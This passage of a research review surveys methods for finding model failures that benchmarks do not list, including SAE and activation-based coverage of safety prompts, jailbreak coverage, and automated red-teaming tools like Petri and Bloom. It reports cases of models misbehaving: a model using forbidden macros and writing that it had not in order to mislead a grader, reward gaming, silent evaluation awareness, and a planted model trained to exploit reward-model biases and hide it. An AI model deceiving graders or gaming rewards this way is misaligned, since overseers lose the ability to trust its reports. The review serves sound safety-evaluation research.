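Bohacek and colleagues tested one gap by adding names to a prompt. Qwen3-4B performed poorly on a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names", so they wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them.

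This is the right kind of test, but it is too small to support a firm conclusion. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. The test used only one problem and compared foreign names with no names instead of with familiar ones, so any pair of names might have had the same effect. The model also failed at reasoning, so the result doesn't confirm a safety failure.

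They also compared their results with two tools that look for weaknesses by testing a model's responses. One is garak, which tests for security and safety problems, and the other is AutoDetect, which covers maths, coding and following instructions. A language model matched each tool's categories to SAE features. The method then recovered nearly all the weaknesses that the tools had found:

| Model and tool | Categories compared | Tool's gaps recovered | Categories flagged in total |
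|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, garak | 11 | 3 of 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, garak | 11 | 9 of 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDetect | 116 | 42 of 43 | 115 |
| Gemma 2 2B, AutoDetect | 116 | 43 of 43 | 116 |

The last column adds the gaps that both methods found to those that only the SAE method found. For Gemma, the SAE method flagged every category, so it could not have missed a gap. For Llama and garak, picking 9 of the 11 categories at random would recover all three gaps about half the time. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the SAE method can distinguish a weakness from a strength.

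Bohacek and colleagues describe the additional categories as gaps that the other tools missed. For Llama, these include "donotanswer", which tests whether the model declines requests it should decline. But garak had sent the model such requests and found no gap. The simpler explanation is that the SAE method raised a false alarm, and only more testing of the model's responses could show otherwise.

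The scores barely changed across 100 repeats, each leaving out a random 20% of the items. Using Gemma's SAE to analyse Llama also gave broadly similar themes. This helps testers who have no SAE for their target model, but it weakens one reason for using internals. Bohacek and colleagues chose SAE features over semantic embeddings partly because the features belong to the model under test. If another model's features give much the same answer, the method may mostly describe the texts. Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature may have low performance simply because it is active on hard questions.

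### RACC: coverage for safety prompts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, designed a coverage score specifically for safety testing. They wanted it to rise when a tester adds successful jailbreaks and hardly move when the tester adds harmless prompts or rewordings of existing prompts.

They begin with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, drawn evenly from a benchmark's harm categories. They record the target model's activations on these prompts and use principal component analysis to reduce them to 64 directions. The score of prompt $x$ on direction $v_j$ is

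$$f_j(x)=v_j\cdot\left(h(x)-\mu_0\right)$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's activation vector and $\mu_0$ is the average for the calibration prompts. Each prompt now has 64 numbers instead of thousands. Wei and colleagues run k-means on the calibration prompts' numbers to get 32 clusters, then measure a test set with six criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage (SFC) | Share of directions on which some prompt scores above a threshold |
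| Top-k feature coverage | Share of directions that are among some prompt's two strongest |
| Feature intensity coverage | Share of ten intensity levels reached, averaged over directions |
| Semantic cluster coverage (SCC) | Share of clusters that contain some prompt |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of pairs of directions that are active together in some prompt |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of clusters with some prompt far from the centre |

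The first is neuron coverage with directions in place of neurons. For a test set $D$ and threshold $\epsilon$,

$$\text{SFC}(D)=\frac{\left|\{j:\ f_j(x)>\epsilon \text{ for some } x\in D\}\right|}{64}$$

For cluster coverage, let $f(x)$ be a prompt's 64 scores and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{32}$ the cluster centres. Then

$$\text{SCC}(D)=\frac{\left|\{m:\ \mu_m \text{ is the nearest centre to } f(x) \text{ for some } x\in D\}\right|}{32}$$

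If a test set exceeds the threshold on 48 directions and has prompts in 24 clusters, both scores are 0.75. Wei and colleagues calculate the criteria at four middle layers and average the results.

### Does it respond to the right prompts?

The RACC criteria were tested on Vicuna-7b, Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-2.5-7b-chat, using harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench (44 harm categories) and ORBench-Toxic (ten). The tests started with a plain set of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts of different kinds. The table gives the average change in coverage across the three models, first for the six RACC criteria together and then for five older neuron-based measures together.

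| Prompts added | SORRY-Bench, RACC | SORRY-Bench, neurons | ORBench, RACC | ORBench, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Rewordings | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Benign prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

RACC clearly fixes one problem with neuron coverage. On both benchmarks, benign prompts raised the neuron score more than any other kind of prompt did, but they hardly affected RACC. This matters when a tester has to pick useful prompts from a mixed collection, which Wei and colleagues simulated with pools in which half the prompts were benign or reworded. Halfway through a SORRY-Bench pool, a ranking based on the first three RACC criteria had a valid ratio of 0.747. The neuron ranking had a ratio of 0.253, well below the 0.5 expected from random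 selection.

The evidence that RACC responds to jailbreaks is much weaker. On SORRY-Bench, adding successful jailbreaks raised safety feature coverage by 5.01%, while adding ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 5.18%. Jailbreaks added less than ordinary prompts for Vicuna (4.59% against 9.51%) but more for Llama (9.22% against 5.23%). For Qwen, the plain set already covered 99% of the directions, so the score could hardly rise.

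Results from other settings are worse. Wei and colleagues recalculated the first three criteria for Vicuna on SORRY-Bench with several thresholds, numbers of top directions and numbers of intensity levels. In their figures, jailbreaks did not raise coverage more than ordinary prompts at any setting, although they write that jailbreaks consistently did. In one case, ordinary prompts raised safety feature coverage by 38% and jailbreaks by 3%.

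Coverage would be useful even if it didn't favour jailbreaks, since a thorough test set should also include requests that the model refuses. But a high RACC score would then mean that a set contains varied harmful prompts, not that it is good at making the model fail. The study used safety prompts and read the target models' own activations, but it did not look for a new kind of failure. Wei and colleagues already knew that the jailbreaks it used were successful.

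### The circularity problem

RACC can't show that a harm category is missing from the list used to build it. Its directions come from 100 prompts balanced across human categories, and it measures every later prompt along those directions. Suppose a new kind of harmful prompt has the activation vector

$$h(x)=\mu_0+u$$

where $u$ is at right angles to all 64 directions. Then $v_j\cdot u=0$ for every $j$, so all 64 scores are zero however large $u$ is. The new prompt looks exactly like the average calibration prompt. The cluster criteria can't detect it either, because they use the same 64 numbers. A real prompt would rarely be at an exact right angle to every direction, but whatever is new about it could easily lie mostly outside them.

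An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows this effect. They built calibration sets from only two ORBench categories and scored test sets of 100 prompts. Test sets from two other categories scored 25.1% lower than test sets from the same two. They reasonably present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. But it also means that prompts about a harm missing from the calibration set look like poor tests, even though they may be the ones a tester needs.

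Wei and colleagues' diversity test has the same limitation. They made sets of 100 prompts from two, five or ten harm categories. Compared with the two-category sets, the RACC score was 21% higher with five categories and 52% higher with ten, while the neuron score hardly changed. RACC therefore tracks variety as defined by the human categories. A tester with labelled prompts could measure the same thing by counting the labels, although RACC would help with unlabelled prompts. Wei and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their measurements would miss any harm categories absent from the benchmarks.

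The RACC paper also argues that the directions go beyond the benchmark's categories. The two example prompts for the first direction ask for a tutorial on spreading fake news and a guide to manipulating online reviews. ORBench labels one "harmful" and the other "unethical", though both involve deception. RACC could well regroup known harms in this way, but this example is weak evidence because the two labels are vague enough to overlap and both prompts ask the model to write instructions. The examples for another direction both begin "Explain the concept of", and those for a third both ask how to make a weapon "at home". The calibration set contains no harmless prompts for comparison, so the directions may partly reflect how people phrase requests.

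RACC is still useful for comparing datasets. A tester could calibrate it on a broad benchmark and then see which of the resulting clusters a company's private test set does not cover. This would show where the private set is narrower than the benchmark, but not what the benchmark leaves out.

### Do SAE features escape it?

SAE features partly avoid this problem because nobody has to choose harm categories before training an SAE. The Qwen team trained theirs on a sample of the text used to train the models, which covers many subjects and styles that no benchmark designer would think to list. If the SAE has a feature for one of them and a safety benchmark never activates it, the method can reveal the gap even if nobody predicted it.

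People still influence the result, first by choosing the SAE's training text. An SAE learns features that help reconstruct activations on that text, so it may have no feature for a rare kind of request or a new jailbreak. The coverage score can't include a missing feature, even if the model represents the request in some way. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Suppliers can also remove features. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Goodfire removed harmful ones from the SAE for a larger Llama model.

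Labels reintroduce human categories, because the language model that writes them uses vocabulary it learned from people. If a feature responds to an unfamiliar combination of tone and format, its label may be vague or describe only the subject of the passages that activate the feature. A tester can read the passages instead, but not for tens of thousands of features.

The method therefore needs a filter, and this is the step most likely to bring harm categories back. Bohacek and colleagues used Gemini to pick out the missing features that matter for evaluating language models. In the prompt, they wrote that such features generally concern safety, performance or the model's awareness of its own abilities, and gave toxic language, harm and bias as examples of safety. If a feature fits none of these descriptions, people might never see it, even if every benchmark lacks it. Their overall statistics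 avoid this problem by including every feature, but someone writing new tests has to choose a few.

A tester could choose features by how they affect the model's behaviour instead of by whether their labels sound dangerous. For each feature missing from the benchmark, the tester would write prompts that activate it, write matched prompts that don't, and compare how often the target model misbehaves. The tester would still need human standards for what counts as misbehaviour, but not a complete list of the situations in which it occurs. Writing matched prompts for thousands of features would take a lot of work, and many of them would probably show no difference in misbehaviour.

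Even that procedure could miss failures that depend on a combination of features. A benchmark with plain weapons requests and harmless stories may activate both the weapons feature and the story feature. Both would then count as covered, even if no prompt places a weapons request inside a story. RACC's pairwise criterion addresses this for 64 directions, which make 2,016 pairs. An SAE with 65,536 features has more than 2 billion pairs, so a tester would again have to decide which combinations to try.

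## Have internal methods found behaviours that nobody had listed?

Internal methods have found some behaviours that nobody was looking for. However, searches found no study that grouped the prompts of a standard safety benchmark by the target model's own activations or attributions and then confirmed a failure missing from the benchmark's harm taxonomy. Such a study may exist under another name. The available evidence is indirect and comes from image classifiers, ordinary text and audits of particular models.

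A few projects have done part of this work. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) looks for groups beyond its predefined harm categories, but it clusters semantic embeddings from a separate model. *FailureScope* (2026) groups benchmark tasks mainly by which models fail them, without using internals. Most of its 25 clusters contain tasks from more than one benchmark, which suggests that failures don't follow the usual divisions. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether SAE features help find groups of errors, but people have to say which group an example belongs to.

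### Clustering explanations of images

The closest precedent is several years old and concerns photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, computed a heatmap for each image that a classifier had labelled. A heatmap gives every pixel $p$ a relevance score $R_p$, which is an attribution of the classifier's output to that pixel. The scores add up to the output:

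$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

If the output for "horse" is 10 and the scores of the pixels showing the rider add up to 6, the rider accounts for 60% of the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues then ran spectral clustering on the heatmaps, a procedure they call SpRAy. This groups images for which the classifier relied on similar areas.

They tried this on the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, and found four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of horse riding. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, which is text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they cut out the tag, the output for "horse" fell. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse".

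The tag produced two clusters because its position differed between portrait and landscape pictures. A tester who treated each cluster as a separate shortcut would have counted this one twice.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, but SpRAy also found something that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 types of object. A second classifier, a neural network, accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

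This is a good example of what safety testers hope for, because clusters built from the target model's own attributions revealed a behaviour nobody had listed, and an experiment confirmed it. But the behaviour was unrelated to safety, and later work suggests that SpRAy can detect only a narrow range of problems. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes it as limited to well-localised artefacts, such as watermarks. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to label groups of images, some of them extremely small, and it handled both this imbalance and complex features poorly. Rare failures in a safety dataset would probably cause both problems.

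### Similar reasoning and shared errors

Inputs that cluster together because a model reasons about them similarly are not necessarily ones it gets wrong. The network that relied on blue padding usually identified aeroplanes correctly, at least on the test pictures. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, raise this objection to SpRAy, arguing that there is no reason why it should produce a low-performing cluster. Similarly, a model may handle a group of safety prompts in a distinctive way and still refuse them all.

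Wang and colleagues wanted clusters of test examples that the model often gets wrong, and for the same reason. They treat two errors as having the same cause if the same training examples influence them in the same way. The influence of a training example on a test example is an estimate of how much the model's error on the test example would change if someone retrained the model without the training example.

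A list of influences has one number for every training example, which is too many to cluster. Wang and colleagues therefore compress it into an influence embedding of about 100 numbers:

$$\mu(z) = \lambda^{-1/2} M^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the weight gradient of the loss on example $z$, $M$ contains the directions in weight space to which the loss is most sensitive, and $\lambda$ contains those sensitivities. The correction is much the same as in *Gradient Atoms*. The dot product of a training example's embedding and a test example's embedding estimates the training example's influence on the test example. The last step is k-means clustering.

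The gradient is what pulls the errors together. For the last layer of a classifier, the dot product of two examples' gradients is

$$\big[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\big]\,(x\cdot x')$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $y$ is the right answer, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a classifier sorts news into "business" and "world", and gives a business story a 90% chance of being world news. Then $y-p$ is (0.9, −0.9). A second business story with the same mistake gives a first factor of 1.62. A business story that the classifier gets right with 95% confidence has $y-p$ = (0.05, −0.05), and the first factor is only 0.09. If the inputs are equally similar, the two errors are 18 times as similar to each other as either is to the correct prediction.

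Wang and colleagues also wrote a version that keeps splitting clusters until some meet a rule for size and inaccuracy. They used it on ResNet-18, an image classifier that is right about 69% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It returned 25 clusters with a combined accuracy of 34.9%. One cluster mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The images that did most to cause these errors all contained a clock hand, which looks a bit like a snake. It is hard to imagine anyone listing "snakes and clocks" as a failure mode beforehand. But Wang and colleagues did not edit the clock hands to see whether the errors went away, so the explanation is still a plausible guess.

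They also tested a text classifier on 7,600 news stories in four classes. It made 475 errors, and its accuracy was only 3% on nine clusters containing 452 stories in total. In one cluster of 45 business stories, the classifier labelled every story "world", perhaps because they named countries. In another cluster, most of the stories seemed to have the wrong label in the dataset, so the fault was in the dataset and not in the model.

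The 3% is less impressive than it sounds because the formula includes the right answer, which identifies the wrong predictions before any clustering. The nine clusters contain about 92% of the errors, and a simple table of which classes the model confuses would probably have shown the two described above. Wang and colleagues also did not check whether the classifier fails on new stories of the same kind.

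Influence embeddings beat the previous best method in eight of nine settings on a benchmark of 1,235 models with planted errors. For natural images with an under-represented group, 65% of the top ten examples in the cluster belonged to the planted group, compared with 40% for the earlier method. On a second benchmark, influence embeddings found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best rival, but had a false discovery rate of 15%, compared with the rival's 7%.

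To use this on safety prompts, a tester would need a correct response for each prompt, such as a refusal, and a sample of the model's training data, which outside testers rarely have. Wang and colleagues also point out that the test set must contain the kind of error the tester is looking for, so clustering can't reveal a failure that no prompt triggers.

### Reading text with SAE features

Language models make it possible to look for unexpected properties in text as well. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Jiang and colleagues provide the most thorough test of this idea. They run each text through their reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest activity of each SAE feature on any token:

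$$v_j = \max_t z_j(t)$$

The result is an SAE embedding with one number for each feature. To cluster texts, they record only whether each feature was active, compare texts by the share of active features in common, and run spectral clustering.

For the school maths solutions described earlier, from the GSM8K dataset, they kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". Accuracy in the table is the share of a cluster's solutions that a language model assigned back to that cluster using only the descriptions. It does not measure whether the maths was right.

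| Clusters based on | Description | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic embeddings | Time, distance and speed | 42% |
| Semantic embeddings | Costs and purchases | 94% |
| Semantic embeddings | Counting objects | 98% |
| SAE features | Steps marked by "first" and "then" | 75% |
| SAE features | Reasons marked by "so" and "since" | 55% |
| SAE features | Direct solutions | 73% |

Guessing among three clusters would be right about a third of the time, so the reasoning styles are real but not sharply distinct. They are also hard to find by comparing what the solutions mean, since the SAE clusters were only slightly tighter than random groups of solutions when measured with semantic embeddings. Jiang and colleagues also instructed an embedding model to focus on reasoning style, but it still grouped the solutions by subject.

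The grouping was new, but it did not reveal a behaviour of any model. The solutions seem to be the dataset's own reference answers, so the clusters describe how those answers are written. More importantly, Jiang and colleagues chose reasoning style as the axis. Someone has to think of an axis before the method can sort by it, and a tester looking for an unlisted failure doesn't know which one to choose.

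### Differences between models

Comparing two sets of responses requires less guidance. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each feature appeared in each set, took the 200 features with the largest differences, and had a language model turn them into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then checked every response for each hypothesised property. These are some of the differences they found:

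| Comparison | Prompts | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 against nine other models | 1,000 chat prompts | Asks for more context, +46 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 1,000 chat prompts | Dismissive or sarcastic, +5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told "You are being evaluated" | 2,000 coding problems | States the aim of the problem, +23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told "You are being deployed in production" | 2,000 coding problems | Breaks the problem into steps, +18 |

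The figure for Grok-4 is the gap between it and the next-highest model, GPT-5. LLaVA-Next is a version of Vicuna with further training to handle images. It sometimes added odd remarks about "everybody" or "nobody". For example, after declining a sexual request, it said that "nobody likes a dirty talker". This looks like an unintended side effect of the training. It is the closest behaviour in the table to a failure, though not a dangerous one.

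The evaluation result seems more relevant to safety, because a test is less useful if the model behaves differently under it. But Gemini also gave more structured answers when the prompt announced deployment, so the change may come from having any such instruction at the start. A neutral instruction would be the obvious control. The change was also in how the answers were presented, and using a language model to compare the responses directly, without SAE features, showed a similar increase in step-by-step explanation.

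Another comparison covered five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. The features suggested that newer models increasingly treat objects as people when they play a character, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed the trend on 185 new role-play prompts written with GPT-4o's help. The finding was unexpected, but it has no obvious bearing on safety.

### "I hope it is correct"

The best-tested finding by Jiang and colleagues concerns Tulu-3, a model that its developers made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on example prompts and responses. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of these examples and looked for features in the prompts that tended to occur with particular features in the responses. They measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

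$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

The NPMI is 0 if two features are independent and 1 if they only occur together. For example, if each feature occurs in 1% of the examples and they occur together in 0.8%, the NPMI is 0.91. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers discarded pairs with similar labels.

One of the remaining pairs strangely linked features for maths, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts with a feature for "hope" in the responses. Jiang and colleagues read the examples and found maths answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". The developers had told the model that generated the data to use this phrase, but it is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to learn it.

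Jiang and colleagues then identified five properties of the prompts that might trigger the phrase and wrote new prompts that varied each one. Tulu-3 did produce "I hope it is correct", especially when the problem had several parts and involved a character. Coding questions with these features could also trigger the phrase, although it makes less sense there. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never produced it.

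This finding was new, included a condition that triggers the behaviour, and was tested on fresh prompts. A safety tester would want to follow the same procedure, though here it was applied to a harmless phrase. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find it. Counting common phrases would probably have revealed the wording, but not the kinds of prompt that trigger it.

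However, the features came from the reader model, so the discovery depended on patterns in Tulu-3's training data, and nobody looked at Tulu-3's activations. The lack of a safety finding is also hard to interpret because the SAE was missing many harmful features.

### BehaviorBox

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It represents each word in context by 768 numbers from Longformer, a separate embedding model, and appends the probabilities that the two language models gave the word. It weights these two probabilities to make up 70% of the vector's total size. This is another way to make groups reflect performance and not just content, as Wang and colleagues wanted.

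An SAE then breaks the vectors into 3,000 features. Tjuatja and Neubig keep a feature only if the two models' probabilities differ clearly on the words that activate it most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a label for each remaining feature, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

The test covered about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text, and it found specific differences that a single average would have hidden. For example, the chat version of Llama 2 7B was worse than the original at predicting this text overall, but it was better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two. These included exclamation marks after emotional statements and "were" after "if you". Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B had almost the same overall score but differed in their handling of tabs, quotation marks and spaces.

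Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether such differences also appear when the models write freely. They chose eight strings from the features, such as tabs and commas, and compared 500 texts from each 13B model. Six of the eight differences were statistically significant in the predicted direction. One of the other two strings was "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow". It did not occur in any of these texts, but in a larger sample of 5,000, Llama produced it 20 times and OLMo never did.

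These differences were new and mostly held up in the models' own writing, but they concern punctuation and style. The study used no safety prompts, and it read only the probabilities that the compared models assigned to words, not their internals. It is therefore better evidence for using SAEs to sort text than for internal clusters. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models by their internals, and describes its method as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", which must be followed by rigorous validation.

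### Turning activations into sentences

The findings most relevant to safety come from Anthropic's audits of its own models, which used a method that doesn't form clusters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the target model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They train the two copies together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

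An auditor can then read descriptions of what the model was computing at a given word, without choosing a list of features or a question in advance. But the descriptions often contain false details. For example, when the model read a text about Korean history, one description included a source that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several tokens are more likely to be true, so they checked their main findings in other ways.

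People had already noticed that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, but the method revealed the cause. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it answered. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The problem could matter for safety because one of the affected conversations involved suicide and self-harm, and a person in crisis needs an answer they can read.

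Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution analysis supported this. Here too, an ordinary behavioural test had found the problem first.

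A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to a hidden failure. The model was told not to use macros (a kind of programming shortcut) but used one anyway, and added a line to its code saying it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. A careful reader of the code could have caught the false statement, but the apparent reason for it was visible only in the internals. This is a single example, and the follow-up experiment used a different model, Opus 4.6, in an artificial setting. Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when a prompt rewarded them, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and adjusting the activations to match, made it give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's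 public service.

They also measured how often Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions mentioned being evaluated. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it was being evaluated. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, from two conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, as expected if the measure works.

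This matters for safety datasets because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. But researchers already knew that models could recognise tests, and they built this measure to look for that. The results don't show that the recognition changed how Opus 4.6 behaved on these evaluations. On a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the measure detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response.

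Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to testing whether internal methods can discover unlisted behaviours. They planted a flaw in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 by training it to exploit 47 supposed biases in the system that scores responses during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this. AI agents then investigated the model with different sets of tools. Agents that could read the descriptions were able to identify the underlying cause without seeing any of the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. They mostly helped the agents explain behaviours they had already brought out by talking to the model.

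## How do internal clusters compare with automated red teaming and clustering of outputs?

Testers can also look for unlisted failures with only black-box access to a model. They can use automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, or they can cluster the responses the model has already given. The closest comparison with white-box methods comes from audits of models with planted behaviours, where tools that produced many varied prompts did best.

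### Searching for prompts

Automated red teaming runs in a loop. A program proposes a prompt, the target model responds, and a judge, usually also a language model, scores the response. The program then uses the score to revise the prompt or choose the next one.

In an early example of automated red teaming, Perez and colleagues (2022) had one language model write adversarial prompts for another. A search that rewards only making the target model fail can find one prompt that works and then keep producing small variations of it. Later searches therefore also reward variety. Some keep a grid of harm types and attack styles and look for a successful prompt for each cell.

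Newer tools test models through whole conversations. Anthropic released one such tool, the open-source Petri, in October 2025. The tester writes a seed instruction describing what to investigate. An "auditor" model invents a scenario and talks to the target model over several turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can normally also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026).

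Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, and saw models deceive, try to undermine oversight and cooperate with misuse. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

Petri explores broadly, while Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic's researchers, measures one behaviour in depth. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. One agent studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, another writes scenarios that might bring it out, a third plays them through with the target, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour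 and then Bloom to measure how common it is.

In a test on ten models instructed to behave oddly, Bloom distinguished nine from the same model without the instruction. The tenth had been instructed to promote itself, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model already did so about as often.

### Where human categories come back in

Someone has to write the seeds for these searches, which can tie the searches closely to a list of known failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, each known failure has its own Petri seed and scoring rubric. For the jailbreak seed, the auditor has to invent a new way of framing a harmful request, and the rubric measures how much the target helps. This set-up could find a jailbreak that nobody had thought of, but it would probably miss an unrelated problem in the same conversation because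 the rubric doesn't cover it.

A grid has the same limitation, since the search only fills the cells that people have defined. Even without a grid, the scenarios depend on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more that leaned towards the Democrats than any other model did. The results also depend on which model conducts the conversation. One of the planted behaviours was growing more excitable as a conversation goes on. With most of the models they tried as conductors, the altered target scored about six points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 the gap was only one point. A low score can therefore be the result of a poor search.

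Judges are another source of error. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated well with human scores on 40 Bloom transcripts (rank correlation 0.86), although Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. Other judges do much worse on particular kinds of test. For one family of attacks on AI agents in *FailureScope*, a judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, but according to the logs the attack had never worked. The agents had only described the harmful step, and the judge counted this as carrying it out. A search that relied on this judge would have kept refining attacks that didn't work.

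### Searching first and clustering afterwards

Most searches for model failures produce a list of separate failures. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second step that groups them.

Their search starts with questions from existing benchmarks and has two modes. In "macro" mode, a language model writes a question on a topic unlike those already tried. In "micro" mode, it changes details of an earlier question, such as a name or a number. The program stores the questions in a tree and decides which one to build on by giving each candidate $v$ below a question $u$ the score

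$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the search has passed through a question and $E$ is the number of those attempts that led to a wrong answer. The first term favours questions that have led to many failures, and the second favours questions the search has rarely tried. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the search has passed through $u$ 20 times. One candidate has led to 6 failures in 10 attempts and scores 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15. Another has led to 1 failure in 2 attempts and scores 0.5 + 1.22 = 1.72. The search picks the second despite its lower failure rate, because two attempts are too few to judge it by.

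To group the failures, Huang and colleagues have a language model describe what went wrong in each one, and an embedding model turns the question and description into a vector. They include the description because embeddings of the questions alone would mostly group them by topic. They cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves isolated items unclustered. A language model then names each cluster after seeing some typical failures, some borderline ones, and similar questions that the target got right. Showing the model these correct answers helps it describe where the failure stops, and testers could usefully do the same when naming internal clusters.

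Huang and colleagues tested 12 models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the failures their search found formed 19 clusters of about 13 each, while those from existing benchmarks formed four clusters of about 60 each. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the search produced 11 clusters and the benchmarks produced two. The method costs less than 10 cents per test question on average. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct, so most of the failures were probably real.

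The number of clusters is less informative than it looks because Micro mode writes close variations of earlier questions, which an algorithm that looks for dense regions will group together. This may also explain why failures from PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, were harder to cluster. On Llama-3.1-8B, 77% of PAIR's failures belonged to no cluster, compared with 37% of ProbeLLM's.

The model that writes the questions also affects the count. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search found six clusters when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and 11 when Llama-3.3-70B did, so at least one of these counts is wrong as a measure of how many ways Gemini fails. Error rates were also higher with Llama's questions, perhaps because it wrote more faulty ones.

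ProbeLLM tested models on questions about knowledge, reasoning and code, without reading their internals. It found new errors, but no safety failures. Its questions have known correct answers, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended tests for future work. A safety version would need a judge that reliably recognises when a model's help is harmful.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

In *FailureScope*, Nicholas Saban counts two tasks as similar if the same models fail them, even if one is a business ethics question and the other a coding problem.

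Saban took 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of maths, science, general knowledge, code and following instructions, and collected results for 18 models. The analysis kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. Each task has a vector of 18 passes and fails, $z_{\text{fail}}$, and a semantic embedding of its text, $z_{\text{text}}$. After scaling both to length 1, Saban joined them into one vector:

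$$z=\left[\,\alpha\, z_{\text{text}}\ ,\ (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{fail}}\,\right]$$

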